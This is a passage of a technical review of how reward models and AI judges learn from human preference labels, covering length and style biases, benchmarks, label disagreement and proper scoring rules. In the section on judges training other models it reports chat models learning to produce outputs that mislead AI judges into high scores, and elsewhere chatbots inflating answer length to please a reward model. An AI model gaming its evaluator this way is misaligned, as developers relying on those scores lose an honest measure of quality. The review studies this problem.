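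Dataset size, mild ratings and prompt source are unlikely to explain the result. The science subset is smaller than the multilingual one, so a small dataset doesn't by itself keep a model from learning the length cue. HelpSteer2-Preference has similarly mild ratings and prompts from the same older source as the multilingual subset, but a model trained on it scored only 64.5% on hard comparisons. The main remaining candidates are the annotators, the language and the responses themselves. To isolate the effect of the annotators, both companies would have to label the same English pairs.

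Wang and colleagues also trained judges on these subsets with GRPO, and theirs is the only experiment here that includes judges trained by reinforcement learning. The English judge scored 90.5% on easy comparisons and 72.1% on hard ones, and the multilingual judge scored 90.7% and 75.1%. Style still influenced the judges despite their written reasoning, but the difference between the two sets of labels on hard comparisons shrank from 8.9 points for the scalar models to 3.0 for the judges.

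The difference could be smaller because the judges started from another model, already trained to reason, or because their reward depended on how close they came to the human ratings rather than on whether they matched them. Without scores for the judge before training, it is unclear how much of its preference for style came from the labels.

When the English scalar model supplied the reward, a chatbot's average answer on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, grew from 3,020 characters to 10,203, and the average number of headings rose from 0.6 to 9.0. With the multilingual scalar model, answers became 2.5% shorter. The English run lasted 430 steps and the multilingual one 90, which may account for part of the difference. In the English run, answers more than tripled in length, although the preferred responses in the English subsets were at most 19% longer on average than the rejected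 ones.

### Suppressing one cue can strengthen another

The obvious remedy is to penalise length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter chatbot with GRPO on the reward

score from a scalar reward model − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

Raising the penalty from zero (λ = 0) to λ = 8 shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the chatbot's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without answer options, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and flattery did not change significantly.

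Dropped hedges are a plausible explanation. Removing a 12-token phrase such as "I'm not certain, but I think the answer may be" reduces the length penalty by 8 × 12/100 = 0.96 points. Reward models also tend to favour confident wording, which adds to the gain. Shorter answers may also have lowered accuracy more directly, by leaving less room to work out or recall a fact. The experiment doesn't separate these effects.

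Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers by eight models to Reddit posts whose writers, according to other users, had behaved badly. Answers that sided with the writer were about 125 characters shorter than answers that didn't, so a penalty on length could have the unexpected side effect of encouraging flattery in this setting.

They also prove that tests on a fixed set of responses can't reliably detect the problem. They construct four cases that give identical results on every such test, even if the tester knows the true quality of each response. In one case the correction succeeds, in another it succeeds but strengthens a second bias, in a third it only replaces one bias with another, and in the last it overcorrects. The cases differ in the chatbot that developers later train, whose responses can combine length, confidence and flattery in ways the test set doesn't. None of the 30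 published corrections they surveyed included the measurements needed to rule out such a shift.

Suppressing several cues together may not solve this. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) introduced PRISM, which penalises a scalar reward model when its scores correlate with any of several features. On RM-Bench, PRISM's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery. Yet its accuracy was 90.6% on easy comparisons and 46.9% on hard ones, where the wrong response had the better style. PRISM did not penalise reliance on headings or bold text. A model can also favour longer responses to the same question even when its scores have almost no correlation with length across the whole benchmark.

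The experiments with PRISM and the length penalty tested scalar reward models and chatbots trained with them. A judge that is penalized for favoring longer responses might likewise start favoring headings or a confident tone, but these experiments don't establish that it would.

### Artifact or taste?

An annotation artifact comes from how people produced the labels, while a taste is something they value in the responses. The same feature can be either. When a user asked for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music as text, the chatbot trained with the English reward model added a guide to the notation, software recommendations and tips on composing. Wang and colleagues think these additions would suit beginners, who may have been common among the annotators for general requests. An experienced musician would probably want just the tune.

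Researchers often assume which features a judge should ignore. PRISM's list of features to suppress includes GPT-4o's ratings of creativity and helpfulness, which many people would consider good reasons to prefer a response. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on extra pairs in which the response with the added feature always lost. The models' disagreement with people fell by 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. It rose by 4.7 points for formatting and 3.8 for flattery, two features that the models had not favoured more than people did. Those rises are small enough to be chance, but penalising a feature that people like is likely to make a model worse.

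One test is to hide the prompt from the judge. A long answer suits a request for an explanation better than a yes-or-no question, so a judge that has learned when people want detail should do much worse without the prompt. If it still matches nearly as many labels, the labels mostly reward features that don't depend on what the user asked. The length-only test in *Data Checklist* is an extreme version of this. But accuracy above 50% isn't enough to show an artifact, because some faults, such as broken code or a false statement, are visible without the prompt.

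Changing one feature at a time gives clearer evidence, if people judge the same pairs as the model. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated much of this work for text classifiers. A language model proposes surface patterns, written as short programs, and statistical tests keep those that predict the labels in two separate parts of the data. Another model then edits each of these patterns out of a text while preserving the meaning, to test whether the classifier's prediction changes.

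Ravuru and Srivastava's editing test, run on a dataset about whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, confirmed that the classifier BERT relied on nine of ten patterns, while RoBERTa, trained on the same data, relied on six. A pattern in the labels therefore doesn't prove that a particular model uses it. They also applied the statistical stages to preference data, but the editing test would be the informative one for a judge.

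Comparing different groups of annotators can show where a pattern in the labels comes from. Suppose two companies recruit similar readers to label the same pairs. If only one company's labels favour longer answers, the likely cause is its training, pay or interface. If beginners prefer the longer answers and experts the shorter ones at both companies, the labels reflect a difference in taste, and the judge needs information about the reader as input.

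Developers could also have annotators vote quickly, then read both responses in full, check the facts and vote again. If annotators no longer prefer the longer answer, their first preference probably came from skimming, but it looks more like a matter of taste if they still prefer it and can say what the extra text gave them. Bharadwaj's team required a written justification for each choice, but none of these studies compared quick and considered votes on the same pairs.

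People may still disagree after reading carefully. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, all three people agreed on only 14 of the 89 pairs that differed in length, even though most of the extra text was padding. A judge that always rewards length or always penalises it will be wrong for some of these readers.

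## Do trained judges predict the preferences of new people on new tasks?

Testing a judge on votes from new people about new requests helps show whether it has learned what readers value. That knowledge should help it predict the new votes, unlike a habit that one company taught its annotators. The test can't distinguish that knowledge from a habit that most people share, because such a habit also helps predict the new votes.

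### Votes and checkable answers

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a common benchmark for testing how well judges predict new people's preferences. Its preference half contains 16,038 votes that 6,120 visitors to Chatbot Arena cast on answers to their own requests. Scoring excludes ties, which removes many close pairs and leaves about 10,200 votes, but each remaining pair still has only one vote.

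The correctness half uses questions from five public tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and instruction following. A model answers each question 32 times, and a program checks the answers. Each test pair contains a correct answer and a wrong one from the same model. The researchers mostly left out questions that the model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong.

Guessing scores 50% on both halves. A perfect judge would score close to 100% on the correctness half, but on the preference half, disagreement between people would limit its score by an unknown amount.

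Whitehouse and colleagues list PPE scores for their J1 judges, for the models these started from, and for several rivals:

| Model | Preference half | Correctness half |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before judge training | 56.4% | 54.7% |
| J1 8B | 60.3% | 59.2% |
| Llama 70B, before judge training | 65.9% | 65.7% |
| J1 70B | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Llama 70B, trained only to imitate reasoning | 66.1% | 71.1% |
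| DeepSeek 27B scalar reward model | 68.3% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek 27B judge | 64.7% | 59.8% |

The larger J1 judge gained 7.2 points on correctness but only 0.4 on human votes, and chance could easily produce a 0.4-point gain with 10,200 pairs. It improved most in mathematics, one of the subjects in its training data, rising from 73.1% to 86.0%. The smaller judge gained about four points on both correctness and human votes, but it started only a little above chance and ended well below the untrained 70B model, so it may mainly have learned to compare two texts competently.

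The fifth row shows a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to imitate the written reasoning of its R1 model. It was not trained to judge, yet it shows the same pattern as J1, gaining 5.4 points on correctness and 0.2 on votes. Much of J1's gain on correctness may therefore come from better problem solving, which a model can acquire without learning anything about people's preferences.

### Were the votes too divided to predict?

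The preference score may have stayed flat because the 70B model was already near the agreement ceiling. Very different models have scored in the same narrow range. In 2024, GPT-4o matched 67.7% of the votes, and the best entry in the original results, which combined several judges, matched 68.6%. DeepSeek's full 671B R1 model reached 68.0%. Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model, matched only 62.7% in tests by Lai and colleagues. If the best possible score were about 69%, J1 would have had little room to improve.

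*Skywork-Reward-V2* provides evidence against this. It trained scalar reward models on 26 million curated preference pairs, and the one built on Llama 3.1 8B matched 77.3% of the votes. A version also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed reached 79.8%. Unless these models had seen some of the test votes, the ceiling must be close to 80% or higher, at least 13 points above the larger J1 judge's score.

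The PPE votes are public, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* draws on more than 40 public sources of preference data, so its models may have been trained on those votes. Frick and colleagues call leakage of their benchmark into training data "a very real possibility". The six other models in the series scored only 65.3% to 70.6%, which is odd because they were trained on the same 26 million pairs and one of them has the same number of parameters as the model that reached 77.3%. The evidence for a high ceiling therefore comes from only two versions of a single model.

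### Did the training data teach preferences?

J1 used no human votes in training, and in most of its training pairs the worse response answered a distorted version of the request. A 70B chat model already favors responses that address the request, and Arena voters mostly compare two responses that both address it. J1's result is therefore little evidence of what a judge would learn from real votes.

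The Skywork scores suggest that training data matter a lot. The smaller J1 judge and the Skywork model that scored 77.3% started from the same Llama model, but their scores differ by 17 points. An earlier Skywork model of the same size, trained on a far smaller collection, scored 62.2%. The models in each comparison also differ in type or in the quality of their labels, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of more data.

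*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by training judges from two Qwen3 models with GRPO and recorded labels. Training improved accuracy on the PPE votes only slightly, from 63.8% to 65.4% for the 8B model and from 63.3% to 64.7% for the 4B model.

Their own method did better without using any human labels. For each pair, it combines the current rollouts' verdicts with the labels it assigned in earlier rounds, and rewards rollouts that match the result. A matching rollout gets a small bonus if its critique is among the most similar to the others. The 8B judge trained this way reached 67.7%, and the 4B judge 65.1%. The bonus mattered for the 8B judge, which scored only 64.8% without it.

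This training gave the model no new information about what people prefer, so the gain must come from something the model could already do, perhaps applying its own criteria more consistently. A rise of one or two points after training on labels is weak evidence that the judge learned preferences from them, since training without labels can produce a larger rise.

### Does reasoning help with taste?

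Another possibility is that written reasoning helps a judge find mistakes but does little to predict which of two sound answers someone will like. That choice may depend on whether the person prefers a warm tone or a short answer, and a judge can't work out a stranger's tastes by reasoning through the problem.

DeepSeek's scalar model beat its judge by 3.6 points on human votes and by 6.9 points on correctness, where reasoning should have helped the judge most. Both had 237,000 preference pairs for training, according to Whitehouse and colleagues, though the judge also went through an earlier stage of imitation. Sampling 32 judgements and combining them with the help of a further model raised the judge to 67.2% on votes and 63.2% on correctness, still below the scalar model on both. These results show that a judge isn't automatically better than a scalar model, but not that judges are especially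 weak in matters of taste.

The HelpSteer3 judge gives a clearer picture. Wang and colleagues trained judges and scalar models on the same human labels and tested both on RM-Bench, which pairs correct responses with wrong ones. Overall, the best judge scored 84.2% and the best scalar model 82.4%. On JudgeBench, a smaller set of difficult questions with correct and wrong answers, the best scores were 75.1% and 73.7%. The results by subject on RM-Bench are more informative. Each cell gives the scalar model's accuracy and then the judge's:

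| Training labels | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subsets | 73.6%, 73.7% | 82.7%, 91.4% | 66.1%, 75.0% | 91.4%, 90.6% |
| English | 75.4%, 73.6% | 84.5%, 92.7% | 69.3%, 74.7% | 90.4%, 90.4% |
| Multilingual | 86.2%, 77.2% | 82.4%, 91.9% | 66.8%, 74.7% | 94.1%, 92.9% |

The judges won by 8 to 10 points in mathematics and by 5 to 9 points in code. In chat they tied once and lost twice, the second time by 9 points. As with J1, the gains were almost entirely in subjects where a solver can work out the answer.

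The judges may have been better at mathematics before they were trained to judge, because they started from a model trained to reason. Wang and colleagues first tried to train judges from the same ordinary 70B chat model that the scalar models started from, but failed. In RM-Bench's chat questions, the losing response is a good answer with an error inserted, so even these questions don't test taste. None of these scores measures how well the judges predict a choice between two sound responses.

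### Creative writing

WritingPreferenceBench tests that kind of choice, and its main result appears to contradict everything above. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 1,800 pairs of creative texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. They removed texts with factual or serious grammatical errors and pairs with large differences in length. Scalar reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy, barely better than guessing, while the paper's summary gives a figure of 81.8% for "generative reward models".

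The 81.8% is the English score of a single judge. The benchmark covered three, all from the RM-R1 project:

| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Average of four scalar reward models | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| RM-R1 7B, started from a DeepSeek reasoning model | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1 14B, started from a DeepSeek reasoning model | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1 7B, started from Qwen2.5 | 81.8% | 73.3% |

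The six scores for judges average 64.6%, which is still 12 points above the scalar models, but the gap depends heavily on the last row. All three judges write out their reasoning, and two have the same number of parameters, so neither reasoning nor size can explain why one scored 25 points higher than another in English. RM-R1 judges that started from ordinary chat models were first trained to imitate stronger models' reasoning, which might have helped here, but one such judge is too few to tell.

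The scalar models are also a weak comparison group. AceMath, one of the four, was built to grade mathematics. Its English results are identical to those of a 27B Skywork model in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error in the published table. The best scalar model scored 62.6% in English, level with the 14B judge. Ordinary language models prompted to choose the better text averaged 53.9%, and those with stronger reasoning did no better than the rest.

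The 81.8% is hard to compare with the PPE scores because of how the pairs were selected. Trained annotators rated each text from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point. This rule removes many contested pairs, so the maximum possible agreement should be much higher than for single votes from the public. Only four annotators covered the English texts, and all had trained on the same definition of creativity. A judge could match them by learning that definition, without learning to predict what other readers enjoy.

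Length may also still have helped to predict which text was preferred. The preferred English texts varied three times as much in length as the rejected ones, and their lengths had a long upper tail. An unusually long text was therefore probably the preferred one more often than not.

Ying and colleagues emphasize that accuracy varies widely by genre. The strongest judge's accuracy ranged from 65.5% on English role-playing to 92.0% on English poetry. Some of the larger differences are based on very few pairs. Scalar models scored from 18.2% to 81.8% on Chinese poetry, but nearly all the published percentages for that genre are multiples of one eleventh, which implies about 11 pairs. With that few pairs, random guessing would score in that range almost 99% of the time.

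The results differ for English scripts, though there seem to be only 23 pairs. Thirteen of the 14 prompted models scored below 50% on them, and three scored 17.4%. Since they all erred in the same direction, these models seem to share preferences about scripts that the annotators did not, so a panel of several AI judges would have mostly agreed on the wrong script.

One small trained judge predicted literary preferences well on the benchmark. This result doesn't establish that judges in general do so, or that this one would do equally well with readers who had not learned the same rating scale.

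### Newer votes

Later results on human votes remain close to those on PPE. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested AI evaluators on 6,858 votes between pairs of websites that AI models had built on request. They counted only votes from people who had spent at least a minute with the sites. Google's Gemini 3 Flash matched 65.6% of the votes when it read only the code. Its score rose to 69.1% when an AI agent first clicked through both sites and recorded what happened. A second model gained nothing from the recordings.

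Part of the problem for Gemini, then, was missing evidence, because the voters had used the websites and the judge had not. Text may pose a subtler version of this problem, since Arena voters know why they asked a question and how much they already understood, while the judge sees only the request.

Chi and colleagues also trained a scalar reward model on 20,160 earlier votes and tested it on the later ones, which involved newer and more capable website builders. When given the recordings, it predicted about 70% of the later votes correctly. This is a good test of transfer over time. The score is modest, but respectable if many of the votes were contested. As with PPE, there is no estimate of the highest achievable score.

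*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) shows how badly transfer can fail. Seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories, each with one story from a reasoning model (GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1) and one from a model without reasoning training. The researchers also built an AI judge from prompts and rated examples. On an older set of stories, its ratings correlated at 0.64 with the average human rating, which seemed to be reasonable validation.

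On the new stories, the judge preferred the reasoning model in 98.3% of pairs. The students gave that model 55.2% of their votes, and individual students ranged from 36.7% to 80%. Since the judge almost always chose that model, it could have matched only about 55% of the votes.

Low accuracy was partly unavoidable because the students' agreement was close to chance (0.070 on a scale similar to kappa). Even the best possible judge would probably have matched less than 65% of their votes. More seriously, the judge represented a divided audience as nearly unanimous, and its preference partly tracked sentence length. Success on the older stories did not require the judge to predict finer differences in taste, because those stories differed more in quality. This judge had no reinforcement learning, but the same lesson about validation applies to trained judges.

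### When the judge trains another model

Judging is harder when the verdicts train a chat model, because the model's responses keep shifting toward whatever the judge rewards. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) compared judges with and without written reasoning in this role. The training labels were scores from 0 to 9 given by a reference judge, the larger AI model gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI. Smaller judges learned to predict these scores and then supplied the reward for training chat models.

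After training, reasoning judges and judges that gave a score directly agreed with the reference judge almost equally well on a fixed set of responses. But when chat models were trained with the direct-scoring judges, their rewards kept rising while their scores from the reference judge began to fall. Chat models trained with reasoning judges reached high scores from the reference judge.

Part of that success came from the chat models learning to produce outputs that misled AI judges into giving high scores. These outputs misled both the reference judge and a different model that grades a popular benchmark, where a small chat model outranked far more capable ones in creative writing. Reasoning made the judges better at predicting what the reference judge would reward, including its mistakes. Since no people took part, the high scores are not evidence that readers would have liked the responses.

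Reinforcement learning also contributed less in this study than one might expect. The successful judges had first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning, and Liu and colleagues found this stage essential. Reinforcement learning then mainly taught the judges to finish their output in a valid format, cutting malformed outputs from 5–10% to less than 1%.

In October, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found nearly the opposite in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Their reference judge, a 32B model trained to predict which of two Reddit stories received more votes, matched 79% of held-out labels. They used it to relabel other pairs of human-written stories, then trained smaller judges on the new labels. Some learned by imitation to name the winner immediately. Others wrote out their reasoning and were trained with GRPO, rewarded for matching the labels.

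The reasoning judges were more accurate on the fixed story pairs at every size. But when the judges were used to train story-writing models, the reference judge rated the models trained by judges without reasoning higher in seven of eight settings. Their average lead in peak rating was 126 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. One reasoning judge also trained a better writer at 79.2% accuracy than it did after more training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

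These results also depend on the reference judge. A different AI model compared 80 pairs of the resulting stories and preferred those produced with the judges without reasoning 42 times, which is no clear preference. Raychev and colleagues also found that in one setting, 94% of the stories produced with a judge without reasoning opened with the same line, which human readers would probably have tired of quickly.

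The two studies differ in many ways, but in both, the judges that won were the same kind as the reference judge. Reasoning judges won in Liu and colleagues' study, where the reference was a reasoning model. Raychev and colleagues used a reference that answered without reasoning, and judges without reasoning won. They suggest that shared leanings between their reference and the judges similar to it could explain part of the advantage. If so, each study partly measured how closely the judges resembled the reference, and neither shows which kind of judge produces writing that people prefer.

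Human votes on the finished models would avoid this problem. Frick and colleagues collected 12,190 such votes in 2024, mostly for nine chat models that differed only in the reward model used to train them. A reward model's accuracy on the preference half of PPE was a better predictor of which chat models people liked than its accuracy on the correctness half. This result supports using human votes to choose a reward model, but all nine reward models were scalar, and the experiment has not been repeated with judges trained by reinforcement learning.

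## What else can be done with contested labels?

A reward of 0 or 1 discards the information about disagreement in human votes. The four main alternatives are to clean up the votes, train the judge to state how people split, specify whose preference the judge should follow, and build pairs in which one response is better by design.

### Removing contested pairs

The simplest remedy is to keep only the pairs on which annotators agree, as the HelpSteer3 team partly did. This makes sense if the dissenting votes are mistakes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million unchecked pairs to its starting set hardly improved its reward models. Curated pairs did help, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on only 290,000 of them beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. However, the experiment doesn't separate careless labels from minority opinions, since curation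 can remove either.

If annotators sincerely disagree, removing contested pairs discards the minority's views much more than the majority's. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer detailed answers and 20% prefer short ones, and developers keep a pair only if three randomly chosen annotators agree. They keep 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 52% of pairs that contrast a detailed answer with a short one. The short answer is preferred in only 0.2³/0.52 = 1.5% of the pairs they keep, compared with 20% of individual judgments before filtering.

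The filter also lets some contested pairs through. When opinion on a pair is split 60/40, three annotators agree 28% of the time, and the dataset then records the pair as unanimous. In 23% of those cases, the label favors the less popular response.

People who use a judge trained on the remaining pairs will still give it contested ones. Its training hasn't taught it to treat these differently, so it may well give a firm verdict on them too.

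### Collecting more votes

Developers could instead keep every pair and ask more people to label each one. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) found that the number of votes needed depends on what developers want to learn. The study used ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 votes on each of 3,113 sentence pairs, where annotators say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

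Kohli trained a small language model on the majority labels, then on all 100 votes, and then on random samples of the votes. Using all 100 votes improved on the majority labels, and the table shows how much of that improvement each smaller sample achieved.

| Votes per item | Matching how people split | Ranking items by how contested they are |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
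| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

Even three votes per item correct much of the overconfidence caused by majority labels, but they don't reliably show which items are contested. With two options and a 70/30 split, three voters all agree 37% of the time, so many contested items look unanimous.

Kohli also tried label smoothing, which doesn't require individual votes. It trains the model as if every label were slightly uncertain, so the labels don't distinguish contested items from clear ones. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and people's disagreement stayed between 0.45 and 0.49, about the same as with plain majority labels, whereas training on real votes raised it to 0.64.

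A smaller test on the safety of chatbot conversations showed a similar pattern, with three votes achieving 90% and 62% of the two improvements, respectively. Neither dataset contains human judgments of which of two responses is better. Kohli expects the pattern, but not the exact numbers, to carry over to other tasks.

### Many pairs or many votes per pair?

The annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. At those prices, one vote on each of 10,000 pairs would cost $1,000 to $7,000, and twenty votes on each would cost $20,000 to $140,000. The money for twenty votes on each pair could instead buy one vote on each of 200,000 pairs. Kohli's experiment doesn't show which is better, because it kept the set of items fixed.

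A short calculation helps. Suppose developers want the judge to learn how often people prefer funny bedtime stories to tender ones. The preference probability p differs from one pair of stories to the next, with variance τ². Let v be the average of p(1 − p), which measures the randomness of a single vote. If developers buy B votes in total and collect n votes per pair, the variance of their estimate of the average p is

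(n·τ² + v) / B

For a fixed number of votes, the typical error in estimating the average p is smallest when each pair of stories gets one vote. More votes on the same pairs reduce only the randomness of the votes, while votes on new pairs also reduce the risk that the chosen pairs are unusual. With 1,000 votes, an average p of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2 between pairs, the typical error is 1.5 percentage points with one vote per pair and 2.4 with ten.

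So single votes on many pairs are better for learning a general rule, provided that new pairs cost little to produce. Developers need repeated votes on the same pair to find out whether it is contested and to test whether a judge correctly predicts how votes split. With single votes, a judge that sees the same pairs several times may also memorise individual opinions, as described earlier. Developers could sensibly spend most of the budget on single votes for training, make only one or two passes through them, and collect twenty or more votes on each of a few hundred test pairs.

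### Paying the judge for an honest probability

A judge can be trained to predict how people split on a comparison even if each comparison has only one vote. The judge must output a probability instead of a verdict, and its reward must be a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected reward is highest when it outputs the true probability. The rule is strictly proper if every other probability gives a lower expected reward.

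The best-known example is the Brier reward. Let p̂ be the judge's stated probability that a person prefers A, and let y be 1 if the recorded vote is for A and 0 if it is for B. The reward is

R = 1 − (p̂ − y)²

A vote for A arrives with probability p and pays 1 − (1 − p̂)². A vote for B arrives with probability 1 − p and pays 1 − p̂². The expected reward is therefore

p·[1 − (1 − p̂)²] + (1 − p)·[1 − p̂²] = 1 − p + 2p·p̂ − p̂² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (p̂ − p)²

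The judge controls only the last term, which is zero when p̂ = p and lowers the reward otherwise. For two stories with a 60/40 split, the rewards are:

| Stated probability of A | Reward if the vote is A | Reward if the vote is B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

The last row is the label-matching reward for a judge that always picks A. In effect, the label-matching reward is the Brier reward for a judge that can state only 0 or 1.

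The table also shows that training with the Brier reward corrects gross overconfidence quickly but fine distinctions slowly. Stating 0.6 earns only 0.01 more on average than stating 0.5, while a single vote shifts the difference by about 0.1 in either direction. It would take roughly 370 votes on similar pairs for 0.6 to have the higher total reward with 97.5% probability.

A reward can favor predictions close to the label without being proper. If the reward were 1 − |p̂ − y|, its expected value would be p·p̂ + (1 − p)(1 − p̂), which is linear in p̂. At p = 0.6, the expected reward would be highest at p̂ = 1, so the judge would again learn to back the majority with complete certainty.

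### *Judging with Confidence*

In *Judging with Confidence*, Li and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with a Brier reward to imitation learning for training judges, using the same number of labels for each. Reinforcement learning used 50,000 pairs with one label each, while imitation learning used 5,000 pairs with ten labels each and trained the judge to write the share of labels that favoured a response. They tested both methods on 1,000 further pairs with ten labels each and measured the average squared gap between the stated and actual shares.

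| Method | Error, Gemma-2-9B | Error, Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training, states a probability after reasoning | 0.107 | 0.157 |
| No training, one-number correction | 0.084 | 0.117 |
| Imitation, 5,000 pairs with ten labels | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| Reinforcement learning, log reward | 0.093 | 0.119 |
| Reinforcement learning, Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.089 |

The Brier reward gave the lowest error on both models. It also raised agreement with the majority label, to 87% on Gemma compared with 83% for imitation, and made the judges more consistent when the two responses swapped places. The log reward is also a proper scoring rule, apart from a small adjustment at the extremes. Li and colleagues think it did worse because its heavy penalties for confident mistakes make training unstable.

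They conclude that many single labels are more efficient than fewer, more detailed ones. This is consistent with the calculation above, but the experiment changed the training method along with the data. Reinforcement learning on the 5,000 pairs, or imitation on the 50,000, would show how much the method and the data each contributed.

The second row of the table shows temperature scaling, which uses one fitted number to make all of the untrained model's internal probabilities for "A" and "B" more or less extreme. On Gemma, this beat imitation training and came fairly close to the Brier reward. Much of the error in these judges therefore came from general overconfidence, which is easy to correct.

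The remaining errors are large. A squared error of 0.076 corresponds to a typical miss of 28 percentage points. Some of that can come from chance in the ten test labels, but removing the most that chance could contribute would still leave a typical miss of about 23 points. If the judge's estimate is 60%, the true share could easily be 40% or 80%, so the estimate gives only a rough idea of how people divide.

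The most important limitation is that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, rather than people, wrote these labels, because few datasets have enough human votes per pair. Gemini played a randomly chosen persona each time, so the judges learned how the votes of its personas split. Li and colleagues ran one test with human labels, on 1,000 examples with three annotators each, and the Gemma judge matched the majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. That result is encouraging about the judge's verdicts, but the test didn't check whether its stated splits were accurate.

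### GRPO can spoil a proper reward

*AlphaBet* gives a formula for the distortion that GRPO causes by dividing by the standard deviation. Applying it to the Brier reward shows how a judge becomes overconfident. Suppose 60% of votes favour A, and the judge's rollouts state probabilities close to 0.6 for A. An "A" vote then produces smaller differences in reward between rollouts than a "B" vote does, in a ratio of 0.4 to 0.6. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference in scale, so "A" votes get 1.5 times the weight they should have relative to "B" votes, and training behaves as if 69% of votes favoured A. Once the judge states 69%, the effective share rises to 77%, and the process continues towards certainty.

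Bereket and Leskovec also found this outside their simulation, when they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict whether disrupting one gene would strongly affect a cell. The model's stated probabilities were off by an average of 29 percentage points with the division and less than 4 without it. PPO and RLOO, two other algorithms that don't divide, did about as well as the version without it. Accuracy was 67% with the division and 68% without, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. *AlphaBet* reports the same pattern in forecasts of world events.

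Li and colleagues also trained with GRPO. If their version kept the division, dropping it might reduce some of the remaining error.

### Rewards for matching a recorded split

When each item already has several votes, developers can compare the model's stated split directly with the recorded one. *SHALA-LLM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with GRPO on ChaosNLI and two collections of emotional speech and text. Its reward falls as the distance between the two splits grows, on a scale from 0 to 1. On ChaosNLI, the distance was 0.375 before training. Rewarding the model for putting its probability on the majority label raised the distance to 0.477, while rewarding it for matching the split lowered it to 0.181. The model rewarded for matching the split also had higher accuracy on the majority label, at 77% compared with 70%.

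SHALA-LLM also multiplies the reward by a measure of the annotators' disagreement, to give contested items more weight. This probably does very little, and nearly all the benefit comes from matching the annotators' split. All rollouts on an item share the same multiplier, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels it unless the annotators were almost unanimous. Without the multiplier, the distance was hardly worse on ChaosNLI, at 0.192, and slightly better on one of the emotion datasets.

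In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect sarcasm, offensive language and positive or negative sentiment, using three to six votes per text. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on sarcasm, the average gap between the vote shares the model stated and those recorded was 0.218 after GRPO with a plain reward for the correct label. With their full method, the gap was 0.146 and accuracy was about a point higher.

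The reward contributed only a little of this improvement. Most of it seems to have come from a first stage of imitation, in which the model learned from examples to state a confidence and explain why people might disagree. The gap had already fallen to 0.158 after that stage, and adding ordinary label-matching GRPO brought it to 0.151.

Their reward also has a flaw that matters when votes are few. It depends on the absolute difference between the share the judge states and the recorded share, so the judge maximizes its expected reward by stating the median of the shares a panel might produce, not the true probability. If 90% of people would call a text offensive, a panel of five will all call it offensive 59% of the time, so the judge does best by stating 100%. Using the squared difference would avoid this.

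None of these tasks involves choosing between two responses. The methods should transfer in principle, since a preference split is also a distribution over labels, but nobody has shown that they work as well on longer texts that differ in many ways.

### Stating whose preference counts

Reporting a 60/40 split in preferences is useful to someone who serves an anonymous crowd, but it doesn't help a particular parent choose a story. To help that parent, the judge needs information about what the parent values, which may also settle some contested pairs.

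*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits a judgment into perception (comparing the responses on single attributes, such as specificity) and prioritization (deciding how much each attribute matters). In the study, 21 AI judges compared 50,013 pairs of responses on 87 attributes and also named an overall winner of each pair.

Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons. On one request for a home workout, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which response was better. All 19 found response B more specific, and all 18 with a consistent answer found response A more insightful. The judges apparently disagreed about which of those qualities mattered more.

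Cao and colleagues describe priorities with a simple formula:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …))

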